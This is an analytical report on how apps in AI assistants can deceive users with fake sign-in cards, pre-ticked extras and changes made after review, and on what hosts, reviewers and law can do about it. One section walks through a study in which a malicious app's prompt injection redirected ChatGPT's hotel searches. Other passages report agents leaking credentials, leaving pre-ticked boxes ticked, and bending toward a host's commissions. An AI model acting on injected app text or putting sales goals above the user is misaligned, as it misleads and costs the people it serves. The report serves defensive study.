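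The exemption covers a whole site, including pages the company adds later. If Lisbon Rooms declares its own address, it can open a fake ChatGPT login page there without a warning. Exempting only sites that need no login would be safer, though it would annoy people who book often.

Rate limits can reduce nagging. After the user declines an offer, the host could block further forms from that company until the user asks the company for something new. The limit should apply to the company rather than to each tool, or Lisbon Rooms could create ten tools and ask once with each. Limits on forms and prompts don't stop a view from repeating the offer inside its own page.

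### Scanning what the user sees

A host could also examine the finished card, with its data filled in, for fake logins and dark patterns.

This is awkward in a browser because the rule that prevents a view from reading the host's page also prevents the host from reading the view's. The host could add its own scanning code to the page before loading it, but a malicious page might interfere with that code. The host could instead open a copy of the page on its own computers, but the server might send that copy harmless content, as the fake OpenAI download page did with security scanners. Component catalogues avoid the problem because the host already has a list of everything on the card.

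There seem to be no published detection or false-alarm rates for scanning views in AI assistants. These rates will matter a great deal because nearly all cards are presumably honest. Yan's classifier for risky tools missed 14% of them and had a 4% false-alarm rate. If a scanner with the same error rates checked a million cards a day, 100 of which contained a fake login, it would catch 86 of the fakes but also flag about 40,000 honest cards, so only about one alarm in 470 would be real.

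Banning views from requesting passwords would make scanning much more practical. The scanner would no longer have to distinguish genuine login boxes from fake ones, because any login box would break the rules. It would still miss some requests with unusual wording, but it would raise fewer false alarms.

Dark patterns are harder to detect. Software can find a ticked box with a price beside it, or a "no" much smaller than the "yes", but it can't tell from the screen whether a hotel that claims to be nearly full really is. Even trained people disagree about some patterns. The host might do better to fix the patterns it can, such as by unticking the box, than to warn the user about them.

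### The case for free HTML

Every limit described here also restricts honest developers. The Model Context Protocol project argues for free-form HTML with examples such as a sales map that users can explore by clicking regions, a 3D model they can rotate, and a form with dozens of interdependent options. Developers can build these with the web tools they already know. The project also argues that the sandbox lets hosts display apps "without trusting the server author completely".

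The first MCP Apps proposal left native widgets, which the host would draw, for a later version. Model Context Protocol (2025) presented HTML as a clear baseline for future extensions. HTML was a reasonable starting point because web pages work almost everywhere, while a catalogue of native widgets covers only what somebody has thought to include.

A2UI's development shows the drawbacks of a catalogue. The basic set has no map, so Google built an experimental toolkit that adds one, with separate software to draw it on the web, Android and iOS. According to A2UI's documentation, its Android library still uses version 0.9.1, although 1.0 is current. A small hotel company that wanted a component the catalogue lacked would have to persuade each host to add it, or do without.

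Catalogues also give the host more commercial power. A host that earns money from bookings might not offer a field for "cheaper on our own website".

Confirmations also cause problems. In *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, a developer reports that ChatGPT's confirmation dialog worked for their app on the web and iPhones but never appeared on Android, where ChatGPT blocked the action instead. Blocking is the safe way to fail, but the developer's customers couldn't use part of the app. Confirmations also take users' attention, which is a good reason to save them for payments, deletions and sharing.

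The case for letting third parties use free-form HTML is strong when users are exploring and comparing options, but much weaker when they are paying or signing in, because a password box doesn't need an original design. A host could let Lisbon Rooms draw any map it likes, while the host itself shows the final price and takes the payment. Lisbon Rooms would lose little from this unless it had been relying on deceptive design.

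The table lists the most useful controls for each deception and what they would still miss.

| Deception | Most useful controls | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sign-in box | A card with fixed fields, or a ban on passwords in views backed by scanning | Requests for a password in a form or chat message |
| Faint or missing refusal | Buttons that the host draws and words | Lists with no "none" option, unless the host adds one |
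| Preselected extra | A card with fixed fields, and a confirmation that lists each extra | Extras that the company folds into the room price |
| Charge that differs from the card | A host-drawn confirmation, with the payment capped at that amount | Purchases on outside sites |
| Link to a fake site | A warning that shows the address, and a password manager | People who misread the address and type the password by hand |
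| Accidental approval | A short delay before the host's buttons work | Clicks on buttons inside a free HTML page |
| Repeated requests | A limit for each company | Nagging inside the view |
| False urgency | None of these controls | False claims in any text or number the company supplies |

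## Reviewing apps before and after they are published

A host can also reject a dishonest company before anyone sees its card. OpenAI and Anthropic both set rules for their directories and check apps against those rules, but after approval a company can still change much of what its app shows.

### How an app gets listed

Suppose Lisbon Rooms wants a place in ChatGPT's directory. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, it would go through these steps:

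1. Lisbon Rooms verifies its identity, and the directory shows the verified name.
2. It uploads its listing text and logo, with links to its privacy policy, terms and support page.
3. It proves that it controls its server's domain by publishing a code there that OpenAI supplies.
4. OpenAI scans the server and records each tool's name, description and inputs.
5. Lisbon Rooms gives the reviewers a test account, a video and eight test cases. Five are requests the app should handle, and three are requests it should not carry out.
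6. If OpenAI approves the app, Lisbon Rooms chooses when to publish it.

OpenAI says it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so it doesn't promise that a person will look at every app. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists the common reasons for rejection: logins that don't work, failed test cases, personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention, and tools with the wrong labels. Most of these are mistakes that honest developers make, and a careful developer who meant to deceive users would avoid them.

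The test account even makes it easier for a dishonest developer to deceive the reviewer. Lisbon Rooms creates the account, so its server can recognise the reviewer's login and show a card with nothing deceptive in it.

Anthropic requires less than OpenAI before it lists a connector, its word for a connection to a server. A developer with a paid Claude plan connects the server, describes it, confirms that they have run every tool, and acknowledges seven policies. Anthropic then scans the submission automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. The form has fields for a company name and website, but the published steps don't include an identity check or a domain test like OpenAI's.

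Anthropic selects some connectors for closer review, in which people test each tool. Those that pass get a "Verified" label and a checkmark. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* still described these connectors as reviewed "for quality and security", but Anthropic now warns that verification "isn't a security audit". Anthropic is now more candid, but users still see a checkmark and may read too much into it, as many people did with the browser padlock.

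The labels have some practical effect. Before users connect a Community connector, Claude reminds them that it hasn't been reviewed in depth. Anthropic also lets a directory connector's view embed outside websites only if the connector is Verified. This restriction is sensible because an embedded page can follow its own rules about where it sends data.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban copycat designs and any suggestion that OpenAI made or endorsed a plugin. Anthropic's directory policy focuses on tools and data. Microsoft's marketplace policies, which cover apps and agents for Copilot, are also useful for comparison.

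| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | No implying that a plugin is "made or endorsed by OpenAI" | Developers must "own or control" the domains and interfaces they use | Names must not "copy or mimic" those of existing apps |
| Misleading design | No "misleading or copycat designs" | No specific clause | Interfaces should be "intuitive and obvious in purpose" |
| Advertising | Plugins "must not serve advertisements" | No "advertisements, sponsored content, paid product placements" | Listings must not advertise other offers |
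| Purchases | Commerce "only for physical goods", normally with checkout on the seller's own site | No software that "executes financial transactions on behalf of users" | Payment details only through an interface linked to "a secure purchase API" |

Anthropic can make written exceptions to its rules on advertising and transactions.

OpenAI's rules cover several of the tricks described earlier. Plugins must not collect passwords, one-time codes or payment card data, which rules out the fake sign-in box. The guidelines also discourage tool names containing "official", the word that helped a malicious PayPal server persuade the model in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Microsoft's rule on passwords is narrower, forbidding apps from asking for a Microsoft login except through an approved OAuth process.

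Neither OpenAI's guidelines nor Anthropic's directory policy bans dark patterns by name. OpenAI comes closest by prohibiting "negative-option billing", or charging people unless they say no. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) also forbid apps from dealing with users in a way that is "deceptive, false, misleading, or harassing". That clearly covers showing "Only 2 rooms left" when forty are free, but it is less clear whether it covers a pre-ticked box with the €18 price printed beside it, or an option to refuse shown in faint grey text.

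Anthropic requires developers to follow its design guidelines and general usage policy, which may fill part of the gap. Both companies could still add a few specific bans. A rule like "no preselected paid extras" is much easier for a reviewer to apply than "no misleading designs", and easier for an honest hotel to follow.

OpenAI's checkout rule keeps card numbers out of the views that apps show, but it also means ChatGPT can't check the price. It is unclear how the rule applies to hotel bookings, since a room is not a physical good, even though Booking.com was one of OpenAI's first partners.

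### Why an approved page can still turn bad

MCP Apps servers declare their pages in advance, so a host can inspect each page and store its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, so the host can detect an altered page and hold it for another review. If a page turns out to be malicious, the host can block every copy with the same fingerprint, whoever submits it. An attacker can get around the block by adding a space to the file, but it still stops people who reuse the page unchanged.

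But a fingerprint covers only the file. Suppose Lisbon Rooms submits a page with a heading and a text box, and its server supplies the wording for both. During the review, the heading is "Find a room" and the box is labelled "District". A month later the server changes them to "Your session has expired" and "ChatGPT password", and the page's fingerprint stays the same.

Scripts can change in the same way. A page's Content Security Policy can check that a script comes from an approved address, but not what the script does. Browsers can reject a script whose fingerprint doesn't match the one written in the page, so a host could require this check for outside scripts. It would not help with text or prices, which have to change for the app to be useful.

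Under OpenAI's current rules, a developer can replace the contents of a ChatGPT app's published page without a new scan or review, as long as the page keeps its address and still works with the approved tools. Users get the new page within about an hour. Changes to the server's results reach users immediately.

OpenAI is stricter about tools. It scans each server daily, and a new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If a company edits an existing tool's description, ChatGPT keeps using the old one until the new one passes. The same checks cover changes to the list of addresses a page may contact. So Lisbon Rooms would need approval to add a currency converter, but not to redraw everything the user sees. This is a sensible way to protect the model, which reads the tool descriptions, but it does little to protect the person looking at the card.

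Claude's rules for connectors are looser. Anthropic lets developers add or change tools by updating their own server, without resubmitting. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* added that "there is no scheduled re-review". The current page no longer has that sentence, and the directory policy mentions "ongoing reviews" without giving a schedule. Anthropic checks Claude's plugins, which are packages of files, more closely. It scans each new version and keeps serving the old one if the new one fails.

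### How often connectors change

From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor, which sells connector monitoring, tracked 2,517 connectors that were already live on ChatGPT and Claude. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of them (37%) changed in some way.

| What changed | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
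| Tools that changed what information they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began sending general instructions to the model | 283 |
| New permissions requested for users' accounts | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting | 21 |
| Connectors that gained a new way to appear, such as MCP Apps | 8 |

The 37% covers every kind of change, not just wider permissions. New account permissions were much rarer, and a few companies probably requested most of them. Slack's connector went from one permission to 34, Brex's added 16, and Dropbox's went from none to eight. If PromptArmor counted these permissions the same way it counted its total, these three connectors account for 57 of the 86 new permissions.

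Some of the other changes had ordinary causes. ChatGPT began reading general instructions from servers in May 2026, according to OpenAI's changelog, so many of the 283 connectors were presumably just using a new feature. PromptArmor did not report finding any malicious changes, although it has a commercial interest in making change sound alarming. The nine minutes in its report's title is the average time between changes across thousands of connectors. Each connector averaged fewer than three changes in six weeks.

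OpenAI may also have reviewed many of the ChatGPT changes. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, jbrodriguez asked why an edited tool description had not appeared. The explanation was that ChatGPT used a "reviewed snapshot" and the developer had to submit a new version. An earlier forum thread describes the same system for apps. If this system applied throughout the study, OpenAI could have checked new tools before they went live, though users who had already connected those apps had agreed to them when they had fewer tools.

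PromptArmor's study is good evidence that a connector can become quite different from the one a user approved. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools to 24 in six weeks, including four that could delete or overwrite things. But none of the study's categories covers changes to the text, buttons or prices inside a view, which matter most for phishing and dark patterns. Nobody seems to have measured how often those changes happen.

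### Lessons from older stores

Phone and browser stores have dealt with apps that change after review for much longer. In *Jekyll on iOS* (2013), researchers got Apple to approve an app in which they had deliberately hidden security flaws. Once it was in the App Store, they used the flaws to remotely rearrange the app's code and make it send messages and take photos without asking the user. They tried this only on devices they controlled. The attack took considerable skill, which a company with an MCP server doesn't need because it can simply send different text.

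*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that browser extensions containing malware stayed in Google's store for an average of 380 days. About 60% of all extensions had never been updated, so Google's reviewers were mostly dealing with software that didn't change, whereas connectors change far more often.

The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by putting unused tabs to sleep, had about two million users when its developer sold it in June 2020. Google removed it as malware in February 2021. People who had installed the extension before the sale ended up trusting its new owner without deciding to.

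OpenAI partly defends against this by requiring a company to submit a new plugin if its plugin's server moves to a different domain. That would catch a buyer who moved Lisbon Rooms to a server on their own domain, but not one who bought the existing domain along with the company.

Microsoft's *Common app review failures* says that most apps fail their first review for the Teams store. But Microsoft tests for bugs as well as policy violations, so the failure rate doesn't show how many dishonest apps it stops.

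ChatGPT's first plugin store had a similar problem in 2023. According to documentation that a developer quoted in *Process for updating plugins*, OpenAI removed a plugin from the store if it detected a change in the plugin's description file. But changes to the service behind the plugin reached users immediately.

### Apps that skip the directory

A company that fails a review, or never applies for one, can still reach users who add its server by hand. Anyone with a server's web address can add it to Claude as a custom connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed. People can do much the same in ChatGPT through developer mode. OpenAI's terms still apply there, including the ban on deceiving users, but under them OpenAI has no obligation to monitor apps.

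Adding a server takes some effort, but honest companies give people other than developers reasons to do it. Anthropic lets a company list a connector with cautious settings and give business customers a separate address with wider permissions. Customers who get used to this may not be suspicious when an email from "Lisbon Rooms Business" asks them to paste in an address. Claude can mark views from custom connectors as "Unverified", the kind of plain warning that research on browsers supports, though some employees will see it every day on tools their own company told them to use.

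At work, someone other than the user often decides which apps are available. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic requires an owner to add a connector before employees can connect their own accounts. This can protect employees, since an administrator has more time to check a company than someone in the middle of booking a trip.

Administrators' checks may not help much with deception, though. A recent Teams feature lets them set approval requirements once for the whole organisation. Microsoft's examples are compliance with European privacy law, SOC 2 security certification, and where the company stores its data. An app could meet all three requirements and still add travel protection to every booking.

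### Keeping checks up to date

The simplest remedy is to ask users again when an app changes. At PromptArmor's average rate, someone with ten connectors would get about 27 requests in six weeks if the host asked about every change, and would soon stop reading them. Asking only when a read-only app gains the ability to change things would tire users far less, since this happened to just 21 of the 2,517 connectors. A host could also ask before an app that has only sent text shows its first view. The notice should name the change, as in "Lisbon Rooms can now make bookings", rather than just "Lisbon Rooms has been updated", so that users can decide whether to accept it.

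Hosts can also pin a version, which means they keep using the approved one until they have checked its replacement. OpenAI pins tool descriptions but doesn't keep a copy of the app company's server. A tool called "Check availability" can therefore start making bookings while its approved description stays the same.

Pinning the page would be more useful against deceptive cards. ChatGPT could store the approved file and show that copy until a new one passed review. Developers would dislike waiting to fix a broken button, and a delay could be dangerous if the old page had a security flaw. Letting developers return immediately to an earlier approved version would partly solve these problems. The server could still change any text it supplies, so pinning works best when the approved file includes the page's headings and labels and the server can fill in only details such as room names and prices.

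Random re-inspection can catch what pinning misses if the company can't tell it is being inspected. Inspectors would need ordinary-looking accounts in different countries instead of the login the developer supplied. Even then, a company that showed its fake sign-in box to one user in a hundred would be hard to catch. Each random inspection would have a 1% chance of finding the box, so inspectors would need about 300 inspections for a 95% chance. Hosts can do that many for the most popular apps but probably not for every small one. They could improve the odds by comparing the text a server sends to real users with the text it sent during review, though this means examining data from private conversations.

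User reports take less work. OpenAI reviews reports of harmful or misleading plugins and can restrict or remove them. Reports should work well for hidden fees and nagging, which people notice and find annoying, but they will work badly for stolen passwords, because victims may never trace the theft to the card that collected them. Hsu and colleagues found that users didn't rate dangerous Chrome extensions any lower than safe ones. A host could make reports more useful by letting users attach an exact copy of the card they saw, because the app may show something different by the time a reviewer opens it.

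## Whether the assistant can protect the user

Reviews happen before a card appears and user reports come afterwards, but the assistant is present while the user is deciding. It also has the user's request. If Lisbon Rooms uses a pre-ticked box to add €18 of travel protection to a booking, ChatGPT could point this out, but only if its input includes the box.

### What the model sees

The model usually reads some of the data behind a card, not the card itself. Under the MCP Apps specification, the model gets the text part of the server's answer, while the page gets the structured data. But when Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Thinking, the structured data reached the model, and ChatGPT removed the text if the tool had an interface. The model could not learn from either part that "Room only" is in faint grey.

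The model may also miss what happens after the card loads. In the same tests, information that a view saved for its own use never reached the model. The researchers also found no evidence that the model received the results when a view called its own server.

Suppose a host follows the specification, and Lisbon Rooms sends the model the text "Double room, €140, free cancellation". The card shows the same room at €140, but with "non-refundable" in small print and the travel protection already ticked. Below the card, the assistant writes that the room costs €140 with free cancellation. The user presses "Reserve", and the card books the room for €158 through a tool that only views can call. When the user asks what they have just booked, the assistant repeats the €140 and the free cancellation. Both statements contradict the card, but nothing the assistant read indicated a problem.

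A host could close much of this gap by giving the model everything the page receives, a record of the view's tool calls, and a screenshot of the card. The screenshot is the hardest of these to provide, because browsers stop the host from reading the view's frame. The host would also need to blank out whatever the user had typed, or a password could end up in the text the model reads.

### Whether it would notice a dark pattern

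Some AI agents operate a web browser for the user, so they see whole pages. Experiments on these agents suggest what an assistant might do if it could see the whole card. The experiments measure whether the agent falls for a trick, not whether it would warn the user, but an agent that accepts a pre-ticked box is unlikely to warn the user about it.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 700 tasks, 600 on websites built for the test and 100 on saved copies of real websites. Each task contained a dark pattern that the agent could avoid. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The dark patterns steered them in 60% to 79% of attempts on the built sites and 55% to 71% on the copies. For 200 human participants, the figures were 31% and 33%. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task on the built sites.

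Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found a much smaller difference between agents and people. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites, including Booking.com, and gave 313 tasks to five agents. They also had 29 people each do a sample of the tasks. The people avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

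| Dark pattern | Avoided by people | Avoided by the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.3–14.7% |
| Preselected option | 44.1% | 13.3–36.7% |
| Trick wording | 46.7% | 34.1–52.3% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60.0% | 45.2–83.9% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 65.5–100% |
| Fake social proof | 90.9% | 92.6–93.9% |
| One option made more prominent | 100% | 95.2–100% |

People did about equally well in the two studies, but the agents' results differed. *DECEPTICON* made the tasks it built harder based on how an AI agent handled them, which may have produced tricks that work especially well on AI. That can't fully explain the difference, because the agents did almost as badly on the real sites. The tasks also differed. In *SusBench*, an agent could often escape by pressing "No, thanks". Some *DECEPTICON* tasks asked for the "best" product, where a claim about popularity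 could pass for useful evidence. A request for a good hotel is more like these *DECEPTICON* tasks.

For Lisbon Rooms, the table suggests that an agent would handle the large blue button but often miss the ticked box and the hidden fee. People miss these too, so the assistant would often fail to catch the tricks its user most needs help with.

How an agent views a page also affects how well it handles deceptive designs. Two of the agents in *SusBench* worked only from screenshots, and they often failed to find the close button on a pop-up. The other three also read the page's code, which helped them find it. But these three did worse on disguised advertisements, sometimes because their software had marked out the ad's button without the small word "Advertisement" above it. A host that gives its model a simplified version of a card could accidentally remove a warning sign in the same way.

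An agent that notices a trick may still not act on it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 designs and examined their stated reasoning. No agent mentioned a manipulation in more than six of the 16 tasks. Two agents noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing information but left it ticked because they could complete the task without changing it. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent did better in some cases by stopping to ask the user.

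Tang and colleagues then had 22 people do half of the tasks themselves and supervise recordings of Operator doing the other half. Supervision improved avoidance for ten of the 16 designs. For preselected options, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%, largely because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they also looked less at the rest of the page. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." An assistant's warning could have a similar side effect if users assume that everything the assistant didn't flag on the card is fine.

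### What newer models do better

Cuvin and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to steer. The success rate of dark patterns rose from 38.5% with the smallest model in one family to 73.7% with the largest. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason also made it easier to steer. In one task, a pop-up urged shoppers to buy a particular air fryer. The model dismissed this as marketing when it reasoned little, but when it reasoned more, it treated the pop-up as a possible clue to a worthwhile product and bought that air fryer.

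This trend is partly misleading. The smallest model reached the user's goal in only 11.7% of attempts, and in about half it neither finished the task nor fell for the trick. It may have avoided some tricks only because it got lost before reaching them.

Newer models show the opposite trend. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to buy the product that best met the user's criteria in nine imitation marketplaces, including one for short stays. Each task had a neutral version and a version in which the marketplace favoured other products through sponsored placement, delayed fees, scarcity messages and similar methods. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts at the neutral version but only 17.3% of attempts at the other version.

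In the general shop, with little reasoning, GPT-5 never found the best product when the marketplace was steering it. GPT-5.5 found it in 11.7% of attempts, and GPT-5.6-Sol in 51.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 90%. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) also found that larger models were more faithful to the user in the setting it tested.

GPT-5.6-Sol also largely resisted some familiar tricks. Preselected extras, discounts, scarcity messages, trust badges and added friction each lowered its success rate by at most ten percentage points when used alone, even when the model did little reasoning. But sponsored placement alone lowered it from 100% to 63.3%.

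GPT-5.6-Sol's main remaining weakness was that it stopped searching too early. In a catalogue of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, the model with high reasoning found the best product in 90% of neutral attempts. It found the best product in none of the 50 attempts with steering, and each time settled for an acceptable one on the first page. A hotel card could be worse, because it shows a short list with no second page for the model to check.

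### Whether it would notice phishing

*OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) covers a report that found AI agents "as naive as people". A case like this shows that an assistant can fall for phishing, but not how often assistants do.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by giving them invented account details and sending them to fake and genuine login pages. In one set of tests, the user supplied a link and asked the model to sign in. In the other, the model was only supposed to sort an inbox. The table shows results for the five commercial models, averaged over different user instructions and kinds of safety advice.

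| Model | Leaked data when asked to sign in | Failed to use genuine pages | Leaked data while sorting the inbox | Failed to act on genuine emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |

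The two open models did worse, leaking data in 66.5% and 76.7% of the sign-in tests. There was no human comparison.

One of the eight warning signs was an unencrypted connection to the correct address, which is risky but less alarming than a fake site. Opus 4.8 missed this sign 90.6% of the time, and those misses account for more than a third of its leaks when asked to sign in. It missed only 9.4% of misspelled addresses.

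When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the official domain and told it to compare that domain with the link, its leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more of the genuine logins. This is encouraging for hosts, because a host already knows which server sent a card and could tell the model, "This card comes from Lisbon Rooms, and ChatGPT never asks for a password inside a card."

The models were much worse at helping the user after spotting a fake than at spotting it. When an email had a phishing link but the account really did need attention, the best model signed in safely through the correct address in only 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in these tests but never completed the task. A useful warning would also tell the user where to sign in safely.

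### Models that look for tricks

A model might do better if its only job is to look for dark patterns. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) found that an AI agent reliably detected patterns it could see in a single part of the page. It found only 71% to 76% of the patterns that involved contradictory or ambiguous wording, though it was right at least 93% of the time when it flagged one.

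It did worst when the evidence was spread over several pages or missing. On a scale where 100% means no misses and no false alarms, it scored 66.7% for privacy settings that users must go through many pages to reach, and 54.8% for hidden information. A screenshot of the hotel card could therefore help a model find the ticked box, but not a cleaning fee that appears two screens later.

Cuvin and colleagues tested a defence in which a second model examined each screenshot and the page's text, then identified elements for the agent to avoid. This detector reduced the dark patterns' success by 28.6% on average, compared with 12% when the researchers described dark patterns in the agent's instructions. The detector worked best against urgency and claims about popularity. It worked less well when avoiding the trick took several steps, and some agents ignored its advice.

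### How an app can turn the assistant

An assistant that reads more of what apps send it will also read more from dishonest ones. This can include prompt injection, which is text that a model receives as information but treats as an instruction. Wang and colleagues showed that one ChatGPT app could use prompt injection to change how the assistant used another app.

The researchers built two apps, a malicious one that found tourist attractions and an honest one that searched for hotels. When a user asked the malicious app about Tokyo, it returned a normal list of attractions but also added a message to the conversation. When the user later asked for a hotel, ChatGPT told the honest app to search in Osaka. In a second version, ChatGPT used the hotel app immediately, although the user had not asked for a hotel.

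The attack worked on all six models the researchers tested: o3, two versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though one needed different wording. The researchers ran several new conversations for each model but reported only that the attack succeeded, so it could work occasionally or nearly every time. They never submitted the malicious app for review. They found undocumented features that made the attack stronger and harder to see, but found no sign that existing third-party apps used them.

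The attack is possible because all the connected apps share one conversation. When the user asks for a hotel, the model works from one long text containing the user's requests, its own replies and material from both apps. Parts of that text carry different levels of authority, but nothing reliably records which app wrote what. The model therefore can't apply a rule such as "the attractions app may not influence hotel searches". Phones avoid this problem by giving each app its own identity and storage, and by controlling how apps communicate.

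Lisbon Rooms could use the same weakness to stop the model from warning the user about a hidden fee, by getting the model to treat the fee as one the user has already accepted. This could work even if the model can spot hidden fees.

The researchers suggest giving each app a separate conversation with the model, labelling the source of every message, and asking permission before one app's material affects another. This would make attacks harder, but some would still get through, because the model has to read an app's answer to decide whether it is safe, and reading it can influence the model. Separation would also make ChatGPT worse at tasks that combine apps, such as adding a flight from one to a calendar in another.

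Wang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI classified it as outside its reward programme for security flaws, which treated prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour. That doesn't mean OpenAI considered the attack harmless. The features involved were still available to apps in May 2026, when the study ended, but OpenAI may have changed them since.

Training can also help an assistant ignore hidden instructions. GPT-5.5 Thinking ignored every instruction that the researchers hid in the structured data of a tool's answer, but it still followed instructions that reached it through an app's messages or tool descriptions.

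### When the host earns from the sale

Suppose a host earns a €10 commission whenever a user books through a card. If its assistant tells the user that the room has a €22 cleaning fee not shown on the card, the user may go elsewhere, and the host would lose the €10. Advertising creates a similar problem, because companies may stop paying for space beside an assistant that criticises their offers.

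The host could end up with an assistant that warns users less without instructing its model to withhold warnings. It might test two versions of the assistant and keep the one that leads to more completed bookings, which could easily be the one that warns less. If the host did give its model a sales goal, the model would probably follow it, as nearly all the models in Jiang and colleagues' tests did.

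The assistant's provider also has commercial reasons to warn users. A subscriber who loses money on a bad booking may cancel their subscription, and a reputation for honest advice could be worth more than many commissions. These reasons are weaker when the service is free and funded by advertising, or when users never find out that the assistant could have warned them.

In *Preventing Incentive Leakage in ChatGPT App Integrations*, a developer asked for a rule that would keep apps' commercial goals out of the assistant's reasoning and leave it free to discourage a purchase or recommend doing nothing. Such a rule would be useful, but it would have to cover the host's own income as well as the apps'.

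Outsiders could test whether an assistant is as likely to warn users about companies that pay its host as about companies that don't. They could show it pairs of cards with the same hidden fee, one from each kind of company, and compare how often it warns the user. The host would first have to disclose which companies pay it.

### The case for a separate checking model

A host could let the main assistant help with the booking and have a second model check the result. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Authority Drift*, tested this approach on a related problem, agents that grant apps more access than a task needs.

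When a page highlighted and preselected the broadest permission, agents completed 98% to 100% of tasks but usually accepted too much access. GPT6-Luna, the newest model in the test, chose the right permission only 40% of the time, and two open models did so 26% and 12% of the time. Newer models can therefore still accept an overly broad default when it doesn't prevent them from completing the task.

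The researchers then added a checker that received the user's request and a plain list of the options, but not the page itself, and decided which permission the task required. If it disagreed with the agent, both reconsidered, and the checker made the final decision. Correct choices rose to 96% or more for all three models, and the agents still completed nearly every task. For one of the open models, telling the agent to grant as little access as possible had, on its own, achieved only 68%.

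This worked much better than Cuvin and colleagues' detector, probably because the checker answered a narrower question and could not see the highlighting. But it relied on the agent to copy out the options correctly, and the checker could not detect any that the agent left out.

For a hotel booking, the checker could receive the user's words and the details of the booking request, without any descriptions from Lisbon Rooms. It would compare "under €150" with a total of €187 and stop the booking. Lisbon Rooms would also find it harder to influence the checker, because the checker would read less of the company's text. It would still miss false scarcity claims and charges that differ from the request.

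Using a second model as a checker doesn't remove the host's conflict of interest if the same sales team can adjust both models. The host could deny that team access to the checker's instructions and judge the checker by missed problems and false alarms instead of completed bookings. It could also let users choose a checker from another company, though that company would learn where they are travelling and how much they spend.

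## Who is responsible in law

Suppose Lisbon Rooms' card in ChatGPT offers a double room at a "member price" of €140. A pre-ticked box near the bottom, in small grey type, enrols the user in a club that is free for a month and then costs €12 a month. It also lets the company share the user's travel details with advertisers. The user presses "Reserve", pays on the company's site, and notices the first €12 charge on a bank statement two months later.

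Lisbon Rooms has probably broken the law in both the European Union and the United States. It is much less clear what ChatGPT's maker owes the user.

### Consent to data sharing in the EU

A hotel company doesn't need consent to use a guest's name for a booking, because it needs the name to provide the room. Passing travel details to advertisers would normally require consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must give it through a clear action.

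In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that users of the lottery site Planet49 had not consented to tracking cookies by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked. In 2020, it held that the phone company Orange Romania could not prove consent with boxes that its own sales staff had ticked before customers signed their contracts. These rulings could matter for assistants, because a host or model may fill in a form before the user sees it.

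Lisbon Rooms' box also covers both joining a club and sharing data. Users cannot agree to one without the other, so it is hard to call their consent specific.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published guidelines on deceptive design in 2023. The guidelines describe "deceptive snugness", in which a company turns on the most intrusive settings by default. They are not binding and concern social media, but the consent rules they are based on also apply to a hotel card shown in an AI assistant.

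### The hidden subscription

The club membership falls under consumer law, chiefly the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which forbids traders to mislead or pressure consumers into decisions they would not otherwise make, including by hiding important information. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, notes that the existing rules cover any trader that targets consumers in the EU, even from outside it. In guidance from 2021, the Commission took the view that a dark pattern can break these rules even if nobody intended it. Lisbon Rooms therefore couldn't excuse the box by saying that an AI model designed the page.

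The Consumer Rights Directive is probably more useful for getting the money back. If a trader charges for an extra because the customer didn't untick a box, the customer is entitled to a refund. That clearly covers €18 of travel protection. A monthly club might count as a separate contract, which binds the customer only if the order button makes clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay.

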